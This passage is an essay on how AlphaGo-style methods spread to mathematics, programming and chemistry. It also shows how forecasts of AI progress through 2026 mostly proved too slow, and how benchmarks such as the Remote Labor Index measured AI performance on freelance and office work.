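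IBM has said that Deep Blue's architecture later helped with financial modelling, data mining and drug research. This is plausible for the general-purpose part of the machine, a supercomputer of a type IBM also sold for other work. But the special chips and position-scoring rules that made it a great chess player had no use outside chess.

AlphaGo's methods remained in use for much longer. *Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaTensor, a program built on AlphaZero. Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying them is one of the most common operations in computing. The researchers turned the search for a better multiplication method into a single-player game. The game starts with a block of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that corresponds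 to one multiplication, and the player wins by reducing every number to zero. Winning in fewer moves produces a method that needs fewer multiplications.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. The best method known until then, which follows from a 1969 discovery by Volker Strassen, needed 49. AlphaDev, another descendant of AlphaZero, built short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time, and in 2023 DeepMind reported that a widely used C++ library had adopted some of them.

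AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, combined AlphaZero's learning method with a language model. It wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After people translated the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, AlphaProof solved three of them.

Other groups borrowed the methods too. In *Planning Chemical Syntheses with Deep Neural Networks and Symbolic AI* (2018), Segler, Preuss and Waller used neural networks to guide a tree search, as AlphaGo had. Their program started with a molecule that a chemist wanted to make and worked backwards to ingredients that the chemist could buy.

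These problems resemble games in that a computer can quickly and reliably check whether a program's attempt worked. A matrix method is either correct or not, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. A program can therefore practise millions of times without a human judge. The need for such a checker also explains why AlphaGo's methods didn't quickly spread to office work, where nobody has one. Even in mathematics, more than six years passed between the win over Lee and AlphaTensor.

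Other supposed descendants of AlphaGo have a weaker connection to it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is DeepMind's best-known scientific success. Demis Hassabis has said that AlphaGo's win convinced him it was time to work on the problem, and that success gave DeepMind confidence and money for the project. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already determined, and it doesn't use self-play or AlphaGo's tree search.

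Even in chess, people exaggerate AlphaZero's influence. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) calls it the first neural-network program and the basis of all modern chess engines. It was the basis of Leela Chess Zero, whose volunteers set out to copy its method. But Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, and its small neural network came from a design that Yu Nasu had published for shogi programs. Programmers had also used neural networks in games long before AlphaZero, as Tesauro did in TD-Gammon.

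Developers now train language models to reason partly by letting them attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding success, which resembles how AlphaZero learned. This doesn't show that they copied AlphaZero, since reinforcement learning, the general technique of learning from rewards, is much older. DeepSeek-R1's developers reported in 2025 that they had tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and abandoned it, because text has far more possible continuations than Go has moves and they couldn't train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough.

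### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

Conversable Economist noted in 2020 that overoptimism in 1957 doesn't prove that similar optimism today is unfounded. The forecasts of the last two years support this caution against concluding from Simon's forecast alone that AI always takes longer than experts expect.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

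The table compares four forecasts for the end of 2026 with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
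|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both benchmarks. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a steady number of points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

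Mathematics surprised forecasters the most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation of the result could take several years. He had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

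Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to master games long before research mathematics. Their combined forecast was six years for StarCraft and 43 years for proving theorems worthy of top journals. The mathematics milestone also required the program to propose the theorems itself and to do all this routinely, so solving one famous problem posed by people doesn't meet it. By October 2026, however, AI had gone on to solve hundreds of other open problems, so even a strict scorer would now have trouble defending the 43-year forecast.

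These misses are less independent than they look. If progress sped up in 2024 and most people expected it to slow down again, that one mistake would make forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated this period, but weaker evidence that they will underestimate the next one. In 1970, Simon's critics could have collected a similar list of forecasts that had all predicted progress too soon.

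Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. As with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, people could correctly predict that a win wouldn't change the economy soon but misjudge when the next win would come.

### The Remote Labor Index

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark of that name, which tests AI on 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals had spent over 6,000 hours on these projects and earned more than $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

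In October 2025 the best score was 2.5%, or six projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported this as AI failing at 97% of real remote work, a fair description of the agents at the time. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8%, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

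The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, or about four doublings. The early increases were easy to dismiss because they were small in percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, the next published leader after the first result, scored 4.2%, which was only 1.7 points higher but an increase of two thirds. Someone who expected another 1.7 points each time would have predicted a few percent by the end of the year.

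Part of the increase came from better testing conditions. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised drafts until it accepted them. Like the harnesses for Pokémon and StarCraft II, these tools can raise a score without any change in the model. But a client who hires an AI agent also gets its tools, so the result still measures progress in what AI can deliver.

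In one failed project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and provide a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude. Projects that take people longer weren't generally harder for the models. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

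Tests of office work had similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks that their research organisation, Epoch, does regularly. The two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, whereas AI had failed every task in a smaller trial that February. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee. A model that completes two thirds of a job may still leave a person with a lot to do, which helps explain why high scores haven't yet had a comparable effect on the economy.

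These qualifications don't mean that progress is slow. They narrow what a result shows about a program's ability on a particular date, while speed is measured by the change between two dates. If every Remote Labor Index score were twice as high as it should be, the best agents would actually have gone from 1.25% to about 21%. That level is much less impressive, but the scores would still have doubled four times. Similarly, critics were right that GPT-4 was hopeless at poker, but they couldn't tell from this how soon a later model would play well.

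A qualification affects the apparent speed of progress if it applies more to the later result than to the earlier one. The Center for AI Safety found an example when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI. The AI judge gave the older models a combined score of about 3%, close to the human judges' 3.3%, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when the human judges gave it 6.25%. The AI judge's scores implied a sixfold improvement, when the real one was less than twofold.
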